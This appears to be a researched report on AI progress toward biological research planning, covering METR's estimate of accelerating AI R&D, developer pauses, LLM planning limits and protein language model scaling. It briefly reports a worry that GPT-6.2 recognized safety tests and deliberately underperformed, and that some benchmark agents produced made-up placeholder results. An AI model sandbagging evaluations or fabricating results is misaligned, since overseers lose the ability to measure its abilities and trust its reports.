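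Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models account for part of the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the results from released models alone could reflect a single jump in ability, with Claude Mythos, and improvement at the old pace otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

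METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

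Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version. METR separately reviewed that report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

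Much of biological planning lacks the clear answers that well-specified tasks have. If the acceleration had spread to biology, scores on the Virology Capabilities Test might show it. The odds of a correct answer on that test grew about 1.9 times as fast from April to November 2026 as in the year before. The match is probably at least partly luck, because the ratio would be only 1.2 if GPT-5.5 had scored 54% in April instead of 52%. The models in that series also come from OpenAI, not Anthropic.

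### Can AI-assisted research keep the trend going?

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He believes that a feedback loop has begun, called recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models.

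Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If the two used to contribute equally, the methods must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
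2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives them equal weight, progress is proportional to the square root of each. A two- to threefold speed-up without more computing power therefore takes four to nine times as much labor.
3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough final estimate is a tenfold increase.

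Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. Kwa (2026), also at METR, made a narrower estimate based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have increased researchers' output more than twofold but less than eightfold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

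The loop steepens the trend only if research speeds up by more than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of a model's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research 50% faster. The table shows how long each doubling takes if it requires 20%, 50% or 80% more research than the one before.

| Doubling | 20% more research | 50% more research | 80% more research |
|---|---|---|---|
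| First | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 9.6 months | 12 months | 14.4 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 12 months | 17.3 months |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 12 months | 20.7 months |
| Fifth | 4.9 months | 12 months | 24.9 months |

Growth is faster than exponential in the left column, exponential in the middle and slower than exponential on the right. AI assistance speeds up research equally in all three, so the fact that AI helps researchers isn't enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

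Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this finding. Recent forecasting errors give some reason to take further acceleration seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

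### Money, energy, chips and slow experiments

If Anthropic's spending on computing grew fourfold a year for two more years, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. The large technology companies that build most data centers are also stretching their finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they can keep increasing investment only by borrowing, raising money from investors or drawing on savings. Investors may be willing to fund this for years, but only if they expect AI revenue to grow too.

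AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, comparable to New York state's use, according to the same page. Computing that grows 2.5-fold a year increases almost 16-fold in three years, so developers would need many new power supplies unless chips became far more efficient.

Chips are also scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers must then choose between using chips to serve customers, which brings in money, and using them to run experiments, which improves the next model. In Cotra's simple model, a shortage of computing power for experiments weakens the feedback loop considerably, because ten times as much research labor with the same computing power makes the discovery of better methods only about 3.2 times as fast.

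Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. Slow physical work hardly affects progress in software, because AI researchers can test most of their ideas on computers. It matters much more in biology, where checking whether a plan works may mean waiting for cells to grow. Models could become much better at writing plans before anyone has tested many of those plans in a laboratory.

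### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training on text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

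Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining will probably have little effect on the long-term trend. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the pause, so Anthropic can still improve its methods. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

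Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model for research that improves capabilities, which acts directly on the feedback loop. Lifland's group projects that if Anthropic kept this wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

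These projections are highly uncertain, and none of the milestones is specific to biology. They suggest that a pause by a single company would delay an advance by much less than the length of the pause. A longer slowdown would need laws or agreements that also bind competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports legislation to slow development but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland favors a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

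### A succession of S-curves

An exponential trend can outlast every method that contributes to it. A new method often brings rapid gains while researchers learn to use it, and then the gains run out. Overall progress continues if another method starts to bring rapid gains in time.

Suppose a new method takes off every two years, and each method eventually multiplies an ability by ten, with nearly all of the gain coming in its first two years. The middle column of the table shows the result. The right-hand column shows the result if no new method follows the one that takes off in year 2.

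| Year | New methods keep arriving | No new method after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 100 |

In year 3, the two columns differ by less than 1%, which is far too small to detect with any existing benchmark. Both columns show three years of almost perfectly exponential growth, but one is about to level off.

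Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The acceleration fits Ge and colleagues' account of separate S-curves fairly well, though it is further evidence against their date for the slowdown.

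There are good reasons to expect more methods. When one stops producing gains, companies have a strong incentive to move people and money to alternatives, and AI assistance lets them try more ideas. But this assistance also exhausts each method sooner, so companies have to find the next one earlier to sustain the trend. A long run of successes doesn't guarantee another success. Airliners became much faster as jets replaced propellers, but apart from Concorde their cruising speed has hardly changed since the 1960s, despite large rewards for anyone who could raise it cheaply.

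A new method may also help some fields more than others. Training models to reason works especially well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and programming. A similar method could keep models improving exponentially at programming while helping much less with biological plans that only an experiment can test.

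## Do larger language models plan better?

Larger models plan better than smaller ones, but unevenly. They can choose among more alternatives and are better at judging the next step. They have improved much less with size at looking many steps ahead without writing anything down, or at working out whether a goal can be reached.

### Planning inside the model

An LLM can plan by writing out its reasoning before it answers. It can also plan within the internal calculations that produce each token, which researchers call latent planning. Latent planning is good for studying the effect of model size, because written reasoning gives even a small model extra steps of computation.

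*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and to write "an" instead of "a", a model has to select the noun before it writes the article. All five models were usually right when the answer was "a". When the answer was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two did better as size increased, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

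The smaller models often had the information they needed. When told that four of five dogs had left, they could work out that one remained, but they did not use that answer to choose between "is" and "are", and still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen also found internal activity patterns that represented the planned noun. Switching these patterns off made the models worse at choosing "an". Making them five times stronger in cases where a model had failed greatly improved its performance. This also worked for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models already had part of the mechanism.

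Longer plans were rare even in the largest model, which could complete a rhyming couplet about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' internal representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But although the models were aiming for the new rhyme, they didn't prepare for it, since the words leading up to it suited it no better than the original words had.

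Hanna and Ameisen think that models separately learn to plan for each kind of task, starting with those that are common and important in training. If biology follows the same pattern, models will learn to plan standard procedures long before unusual ones.

### Wider plans, but hardly deeper ones

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps ahead a model can plan internally. In its puzzle, several branches of equal length spread out from a starting point. The model reads a list of the connections between points and the endpoint of one branch, and must name the first point on the way there. All the branches look alike from the start, so the model has to trace the whole route. The puzzle requires deeper planning when the branches are longer and broader planning when there are more of them.

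Xu and colleagues trained most of the models on the puzzle, rewarding only correct final answers and allowing no written reasoning. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, so they gave it solved examples in the prompt and switched off its reasoning. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model did clearly better than guessing.

| Model | Parameters | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained only on the puzzle | 1.6 million | 3 steps |
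| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | not published | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, examples only | not published | 7 steps |

Qwen 2.5-7B has over 4,000 times as many parameters as the small model but could not plan any deeper. It did handle more alternatives, perfectly solving three-step puzzles with ten branches, on which the small model failed completely.

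Qwen 3-32B is 20,000 times the size of the small model, a difference of about 14 doublings, and its planning depth is two steps greater. That is about seven doublings per step. If the relationship held, exponential growth in size would produce only linear growth in depth. This estimate is very rough because the larger models also had far more training on other text.

Models seem to be limited mainly by their ability to discover a method. Models trained only on puzzles of six to eight steps never beat chance, but some models trained on shorter puzzles then beat chance on puzzles of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which small models learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the route backward from the end, the models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the study,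 after only 20 training updates.

### Two planning abilities

Written reasoning helps with some parts of planning more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from three families on 1,040 formal planning questions. The models answered directly, reasoned in writing first, or worked as agents that kept notes on the routes they had explored and the dead ends they had found.

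Huang and colleagues concluded that the questions draw on two abilities:

- **Operational reasoning** is working out which actions are possible now and what each would change.
- **Structural enumeration** is working out whether a goal can be reached at all, and which stages every successful plan must pass through.

Someone cooking dinner uses operational reasoning to recognize that a cake must cool before it is iced, and structural enumeration to work out whether one oven can produce the whole meal by seven o'clock.

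The statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity multiplies two probabilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each a question requires. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model's operational reasoning is 3 units above what a question requires and its structural enumeration is exactly what the question requires. Its chance of success is 0.953 × 0.5, or about 48%. Adding 2 units of operational reasoning raises this only to about 50%, but adding 2 units of structural enumeration instead raises it to 84%.

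Performance on operational reasoning improved with model size and with written reasoning, while performance on structural enumeration stayed roughly the same. Of the eight models that worked with the agent software, only one had higher overall accuracy when it kept notes than when it used ordinary written reasoning.

The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than the evidence for uneven progress. The two-ability formula correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers that Huang and colleagues had not used for fitting, compared with 84.7% for a formula with one ability. Formulas with three or four abilities did very slightly better, but they used many more adjustable numbers.

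Better training might also improve the weaker ability without a larger model. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it correctly judged whether a proposed answer was valid 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgments. This suggests that the models had some relevant information that didn't reach their answers.

### What the puzzles can show about leading agents

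Language models can begin to plan as they get larger, yet improve only slowly at planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen mostly tested whether a model could look a word or two ahead, which the smallest models could not do and the largest usually could. Xu and colleagues tested how much further the largest models could look ahead and found that it was only a few steps.

The results on written reasoning are harder to reconcile, because writing out the steps solved Xu and colleagues' problem but had almost no effect on structural enumeration. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues taught their models exactly which method to write out, and the puzzle only required repeating it, while Huang and colleagues used models without special training. Huang and colleagues' questions also required a different kind of search, because showing that a goal can't be reached means ruling out every route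 to it. Writing helps a model follow one route but doesn't ensure that it checks all the others.

Puzzles are useful because researchers can control their difficulty exactly and rule out shortcuts. They show that more parameters don't automatically bring deeper planning. But they can't establish a limit on how well leading agents plan, because those agents write out long chains of reasoning, run code and look up what they don't know. The largest model that Huang and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters. Developers also train leading models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on models to plan. GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person a week, which it could hardly do if a seven-step limit applied to agents.

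The puzzles may make planning look harder than it is in practice, because real tasks contain clues that a symmetrical map lacks. But they are easier than biology in one respect, because the question includes all the rules. A biologist often learns that a rule was missing only when an experiment fails.

### How small errors add up

If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing a plan with n steps is pⁿ, where p is the reliability of each step. For a 20-step plan:

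- At 95% reliability per step, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.
- At 99% reliability per step, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Raising each step's success rate by four percentage points therefore raises the whole plan's success rate by 46 points. The table gives more cases.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0% | about 0% |
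| 80% | 1.2% | about 0% |
| 90% | 12.2% | about 0% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

A model could improve from 50% to 80% reliability per step and barely raise its score on a test of complete 20-step plans. The score rises sharply as the average number of mistakes per plan falls below one. A 20-step plan contains an average of four mistakes at 80% reliability, one at 95%, and 0.2 at 99%. For a 100-step plan, the sharp rise comes at around 99%.

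A long run of near-zero scores on complete plans is therefore weak evidence that models aren't improving, and a sudden jump is equally weak evidence that progress has accelerated. In both cases, the reliability of each step may have been rising smoothly. Evaluators can anticipate improvement on complete plans if they score individual steps too.

Checking for mistakes can make an agent much more likely to complete a long plan. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right, then checks each step and finds and fixes four-fifths of its mistakes. Only 1% of steps still contain a mistake, so its chance of completing the 20-step plan rises from 36% to 82%. A model that made a fifth as many errors would do equally well without checking. Checking is often easy in programming, because an agent can run its code after every change.

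In laboratory biology, the first clear sign of a mistake may come at the end of the experiment. With no checks along the way, an agent whose plans succeed 36% of the time would need 2.8 attempts on average, which would take more than eight weeks if each attempt took three weeks. Even early results may be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An agent that misreads such data may change a correct step and leave the actual mistake in place.

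The 36% figure also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that all of a model's mistakes come from a single misunderstanding that affects 5% of plans and ruins every step in them. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but 95% of plans succeed instead of 36%. Repeating a failed plan no longer helps, though, because the model will misunderstand it again. Real plans probably fall between these extremes.

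### Analyses the size of a whole study

BixBench3 tests whether agents can plan how to carry out an analysis by having them try to reproduce published ones. For each task, the agent gets the research question, a general plan and an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data, and has to work out the details. Koch and colleagues point out that the tasks don't test whether an agent can decide which analyses are worth doing.

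An average attempt cost $43 and processed 102 million tokens, while the largest ran for 24 hours, processed 1.07 billion tokens and cost $525. Scores ranged from zero for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that cost more to run generally scored higher, but there were clear exceptions. Kimi K3, for example, scored only one point below GPT-5.6 Sol and cost 55% less. Cost is only a loose guide to a model's size, so these results can't isolate the effect of scale.

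Koch and colleagues had a separate LLM review each run and label what had gone wrong, including incorrect methods, incomplete data, unusable output files and made-up placeholder results. Two problems stood out in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, where agents stopped too early about 2.0 times as often as in runs overall and got stuck repeating failed attempts about 2.2 times as often. Among the 65 highest-scoring runs, only one stopped too early and none got stuck.

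These are failures to correct a plan. Retrying is no substitute for checking, because an agent gains nothing by repeating a failed command unchanged. The association with low scores is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the reviewing LLM had access to each run's grades, which may have led it to report more faults in low-scoring runs.

Agents generally succeeded less often on outputs that took more stages of analysis. They reproduced 30% of the outputs that came directly from the raw data and 24% of those that took three or more stages. If each stage had succeeded independently 30% of the time, the rate after three stages would have been under 3%. The actual drop may have been smaller because some later results survive small errors in earlier ones and some early steps are harder to match exactly.

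Success also varied across tasks and fields. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored within two points of each other overall, but on one task about gene activity in fruit flies, GLM 5.2 scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 25%. Models did best in microbiology, immunology, and evolution and ecology, and worst in neuroscience and cell biology. We would expect this unevenness if models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time.

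Models show a similar gap between partial and complete success on shorter tasks. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues tested five models on 750 ordinary research tasks written by 173 scientists. The tasks include designing experiments, interpreting results and finding out what went wrong, and take an average of about four steps of reasoning or decision-making. Passing a task required 70% of its points. The best model, a life sciences model called GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

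A moderate improvement in each part of the work could make many more answers good enough to use. If passing meant getting four independent steps right, a pass rate of 36.1% would mean that each step was right about 78% of the time. Raising that to 90% would increase the pass rate to 66%. The actual scoring is more forgiving, but the same principle applies. All five models predate GPT-6, so the scores understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

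### Predicting results and inventing methods

Choosing a good experiment depends partly on predicting its result. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, includes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of this skill. According to the design quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis.

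Because the results are unpublished, a model can't have memorized them, which is a major advantage over tests based on published papers. But 21 results is a small sample. If we count each estimate above 50% as a "yes", a model that guessed at random would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so a model would have to get at least 15 right, or 71%, before we could be fairly confident that it was doing better than chance. Even then, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. Results from the same academic may also resemble one another, which would make the effective sample even smaller. A test of this size could only detect a very large improvement from one model to another.

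In EUREKA-Bench, another exploratory OpenAI test, a model has to develop new computational methods for prediction problems in biology, such as predicting the stability of proteins. OpenAI scores a method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. The separate grades matter because a model could score well on accuracy by copying a standard method, or on novelty by proposing a useless one. However, a computer can check these predictions quickly, so success would tell us less about how well models make plans that have to be tested in a laboratory.

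A third exploratory test comes closer to laboratory planning. Sequitur Research gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated project with harmless organisms, equivalent to several weeks' work, and measured how much of it the model could carry out without help. The model had to design the experiment, interpret the data and recover from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, so the result would be weak evidence of what someone with poor facilities could achieve.

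GPT-6.2 brought little change on OpenAI's established tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports slightly lower results on the biology tests for OpenAI's "High" risk level and small net progress on those for the more serious "Critical" level. SecureBio also found mixed changes. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case the scores would understate its abilities.

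Language models are still relatively weak at novel work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents performed better on well-documented biological work than on work that needed novel reasoning. Two experts in pandemic science who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI similarly judged that it struggled to combine known biological concepts creatively.

The weakness varies by task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, also from November 2026, reports that GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Designing a new molecule is creative work, but the problem is narrow and has a clear measure of success, whereas planning a research project also involves choosing the problem and the measure.

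## Do models trained on biological data improve with scale?

Larger biological AI models have been better at some tasks, such as generating varied proteins, but beyond a moderate size they have often been worse at predicting the effects of mutations. LLM agents can use these models' predictions in their plans, so if the biological models stopped improving, they could limit the combined system even while LLMs kept getting better.

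### How much an agent depends on its tools

*AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of BioReason, a system that feeds a DNA model's output into an LLM. Without the DNA model, the LLM was right 49% of the time about whether a human genetic variant causes disease. Adding the DNA model Evo 2 raised this to 80%, but adding another, Nucleotide Transformer, raised it only to 61%. When the questions described the gene and its role in words, the LLM alone scored 90% and the DNA model made little difference, so the specialized model seemed to matter most where text did not contain the answer.

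A later check casts doubt on that explanation. BioReason was just as accurate when testers shuffled its biological inputs, so it may have gained little from the biology in them.

Agents can also disregard their tools' results. Cai, Kleist and colleagues describe an agent that correctly named a gene involved in cholesterol levels and cited a DNA model's score as evidence, although the model had scored two other genes higher. The LLM had probably learned the right answer from published papers. A plateau in a biological AI model's performance therefore limits an agent only on questions where it relies on that model and has no better source.

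### How a protein language model judges a mutation

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, much as an LLM learns from text. One common training method hides some of the letters, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Nobody has to label the proteins. Evolution has already removed most versions that don't work, so the letters that remain at each position carry information about what the protein needs to function.

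Biologists use such a model to estimate how a mutation affects a protein's fitness, meaning how well the protein does whatever an experiment measures, such as staying folded or supporting cell growth. The usual score compares two probabilities:

score = ln(probability of the new amino acid / probability of the natural one)

For example, at one position in ubiquitin, a small protein found in human, plant and yeast cells, a model might give the natural amino acid a probability of 40% and two alternatives 20% and 0.4%. The alternatives would score −0.7 and −4.6, so the model predicts little harm from the first and serious damage from the second.

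To test such predictions, laboratories make many mutated versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. Researchers then calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### The scaling wall

Protein language models get better at the task they train on, predicting hidden amino acids, as they scale. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* reports that prediction error across more than 300 models, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, followed scaling laws like those for LLMs. But these predictions are useful only if they lead to better answers about how proteins behave.

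*ProteinGym* (Notin, Kollasch and colleagues) introduced a benchmark widely used to check whether protein models improve with scale. It includes 217 sets of laboratory measurements covering millions of mutated proteins, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026). Pascal Notin later argued in *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?* that size had stopped helping, because performance on ProteinGym levels off at around 1 billion parameters and falls beyond about 5 billion in several separately developed families of models. The leading methods also use three-dimensional structures and the aligned sequences of related proteins. Even very simple methods that combine the two beat protein language models with billions of parameters.

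*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) gives three examples of protein families in which medium-sized models beat the largest.

| Family | Better at ranking mutations | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

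The correlations are still far below 1, so saturation doesn't explain this pattern. The large models seem to have capacity they barely use for the task. *From Words to Amino Acids* measured how well ESM2 models ranked mutations after each layer, or stage, of their calculations. In models with fewer than 650 million parameters, performance rose fairly steadily from layer to layer. Larger models already performed well by their middle layers, and the remaining layers added little.

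Carlin, who admires ProteinGym, objects to reporting a single average over its very different measurements, which range from binding strength to growth rate. A flat average could hide gains on some kinds of measurement and losses on others. But there is also evidence of weak scaling beyond that average. *Understanding Transfer Learning with Protein Language Models*, an earlier study, ran 370 experiments on a range of tasks and found that performance on many of them did not improve with model size.

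### Why a larger model can rank mutations worse

Hou and colleagues, writing in *Nature Computational Science*, trace the decline to the way the score works:

1. Training rewards a model for giving the natural amino acid a high probability. Larger models do this better.
2. The probabilities of the 20 amino acids at a position add up to 100%. A higher probability for the natural one leaves less for the other 19.
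3. A model that is nearly certain of the natural amino acid at every position therefore gives almost every mutation a very bad score, whether or not the mutation does any harm.

A model that has learned nothing fails in the opposite way, by giving all 20 amino acids the same probability, so that every mutation scores zero.

The invented example in the table shows how the useful information can grow and then shrink. At a critical position, the protein needs one particular amino acid, while at a flexible position others work too. In the example, the 19 alternatives share the remaining probability equally.

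| Model | Probability of the natural amino acid: critical / flexible position | Score of a mutation: critical / flexible position | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6% / 5% | −0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 80% / 15% | −4.3 / −1.2 | 3.1 |
| Large | 99% / 98% | −7.5 / −6.8 | 0.7 |

The Spearman correlation depends only on order, so very low scores wouldn't reduce it if the mutations stayed in the right order. But random errors can easily reverse the order of two mutations with similar scores, and these errors can be large. Hou and colleagues compared five models that differed only in the random choices made during training. For one protein, the typical probability assigned to the natural amino acid was about 33% in one model and 10% in another.

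Real data on PTEN, a human protein that helps prevent tumors, show the same rise and fall in accuracy as models get larger. About 20% of PTEN mutations are harmful in experiments. The ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reproduced the split between harmful and harmless mutations, with correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for the protein's stability. The smallest ESM2 model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion, both had correlations below 0.3 on each measure.

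Across 154 sets of ProteinGym measurements, the models did best on proteins whose natural amino acids they gave a typical probability of about 30%. Near that level, all six ESM2 models performed about equally well, whatever their size. Medium-sized models had higher average scores because they gave more of the proteins a typical probability near that level.

Hou and colleagues think a model's probabilities best match the record of evolution in this moderate range. To check, they compared ESM models with simpler models, each built from a single protein's relatives to show directly which positions evolution has preserved. The more closely ESM models matched that pattern, the better they ranked mutations, and the match was closest at moderate probabilities.

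The simpler models also showed no decline at high probabilities. At the 10% of positions where one of them, EVE, was most confident, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful. The average was 8.5 for the smallest ESM2 model and 9.0 for the largest, so making the model almost 1,900 times larger closed little of the gap with EVE.

This explanation applies only to scores computed directly from a model's probabilities. Hou and colleagues don't expect this decline in models trained directly on laboratory measurements. The decline hasn't begun for proteins that are rare in the databases, because even the largest models still give them fairly low probabilities.

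### Where size still helps

Larger models have done better at generating new proteins, which is a different task from ranking mutations. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained the ProGen3 models on 3.4 billion proteins and tested some of the models' output in the laboratory. The larger models generated viable proteins from a much wider range of families.

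*Introducing ProGen3* (2025), by the model's developer, Profluent, reports that the 46-billion-parameter model generated 59% more protein diversity than the 3-billion-parameter model and 198% more than the 339-million-parameter model. But cells typically produced the proteins from all the models at levels similar to those of natural relatives, so the larger models showed no obvious gain on this basic test of quality.

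The gains in diversity also shrank as the models grew. Profluent's figures imply that each doubling of size added about 22% more diversity between 339 million and 3 billion parameters, but only about 12% between 3 billion and 46 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Profluent also sells proteins that its models design, so it has an interest in showing that larger models work better.

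ProGen3 provides evidence both for and against improvement with scale. Its largest model is worse than its medium-sized ones at ranking mutations, but further training on laboratory data, which developers call alignment, raised that model's correlation with measured fitness from 33.1% to 67.3%. Alignment helped models of every size, and larger ones most. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) reports a similar pattern for ESM3, whose largest version has 98 billion parameters. Large models evidently contain useful information that their raw probabilities don't reveal, so performance stops improving with scale partly because of how researchers extract predictions.

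Widatalla, Borah and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO*, describe an "alignment gap" between what a model learns from unlabeled proteins and the function a scientist cares about. They trained an existing model to prefer more stable proteins. It then predicted stability about as well as specialized models, and the benefit extended to proteins outside its training data. This approach depends on laboratory measurements, which are much scarcer than sequences.

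Structure prediction has kept improving too. *ESM Cambrian*, from the California research organization Biohub, introduces ESMC, a family of models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Biohub reports that each larger model was better at predicting which parts of a folded protein touch. ESMC models also matched or beat much larger models of the previous generation, which suggests that better data and training can substitute for size.

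In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released the ESMC family and ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures, and said that its system could design proteins that bind to chosen targets in laboratory experiments. Latent Space, a technology publication, reports that ESMFold2 outperformed earlier models at predicting how proteins interact, even though it is a fairly ordinary language model. Using more computing power during prediction also improved results across five medical targets, so developers can get better results from a protein model without making it larger.

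### Does a growing database help?

Developers scale models by adding training data as well as by making them larger. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested the effect of data with 14 models of the same design, each trained on a different year's version of one large protein database, from 2011 to 2024. The paper compared the models' rankings of mutations with 213 sets of ProteinGym measurements.

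The models improved over the period, but unevenly. Performance fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained about a billion sequences. The best year's average correlation was 0.38. Hou and colleagues got about 0.36 just by counting how often each amino acid appears at each position in related proteins, though on a somewhat different selection of ProteinGym data.

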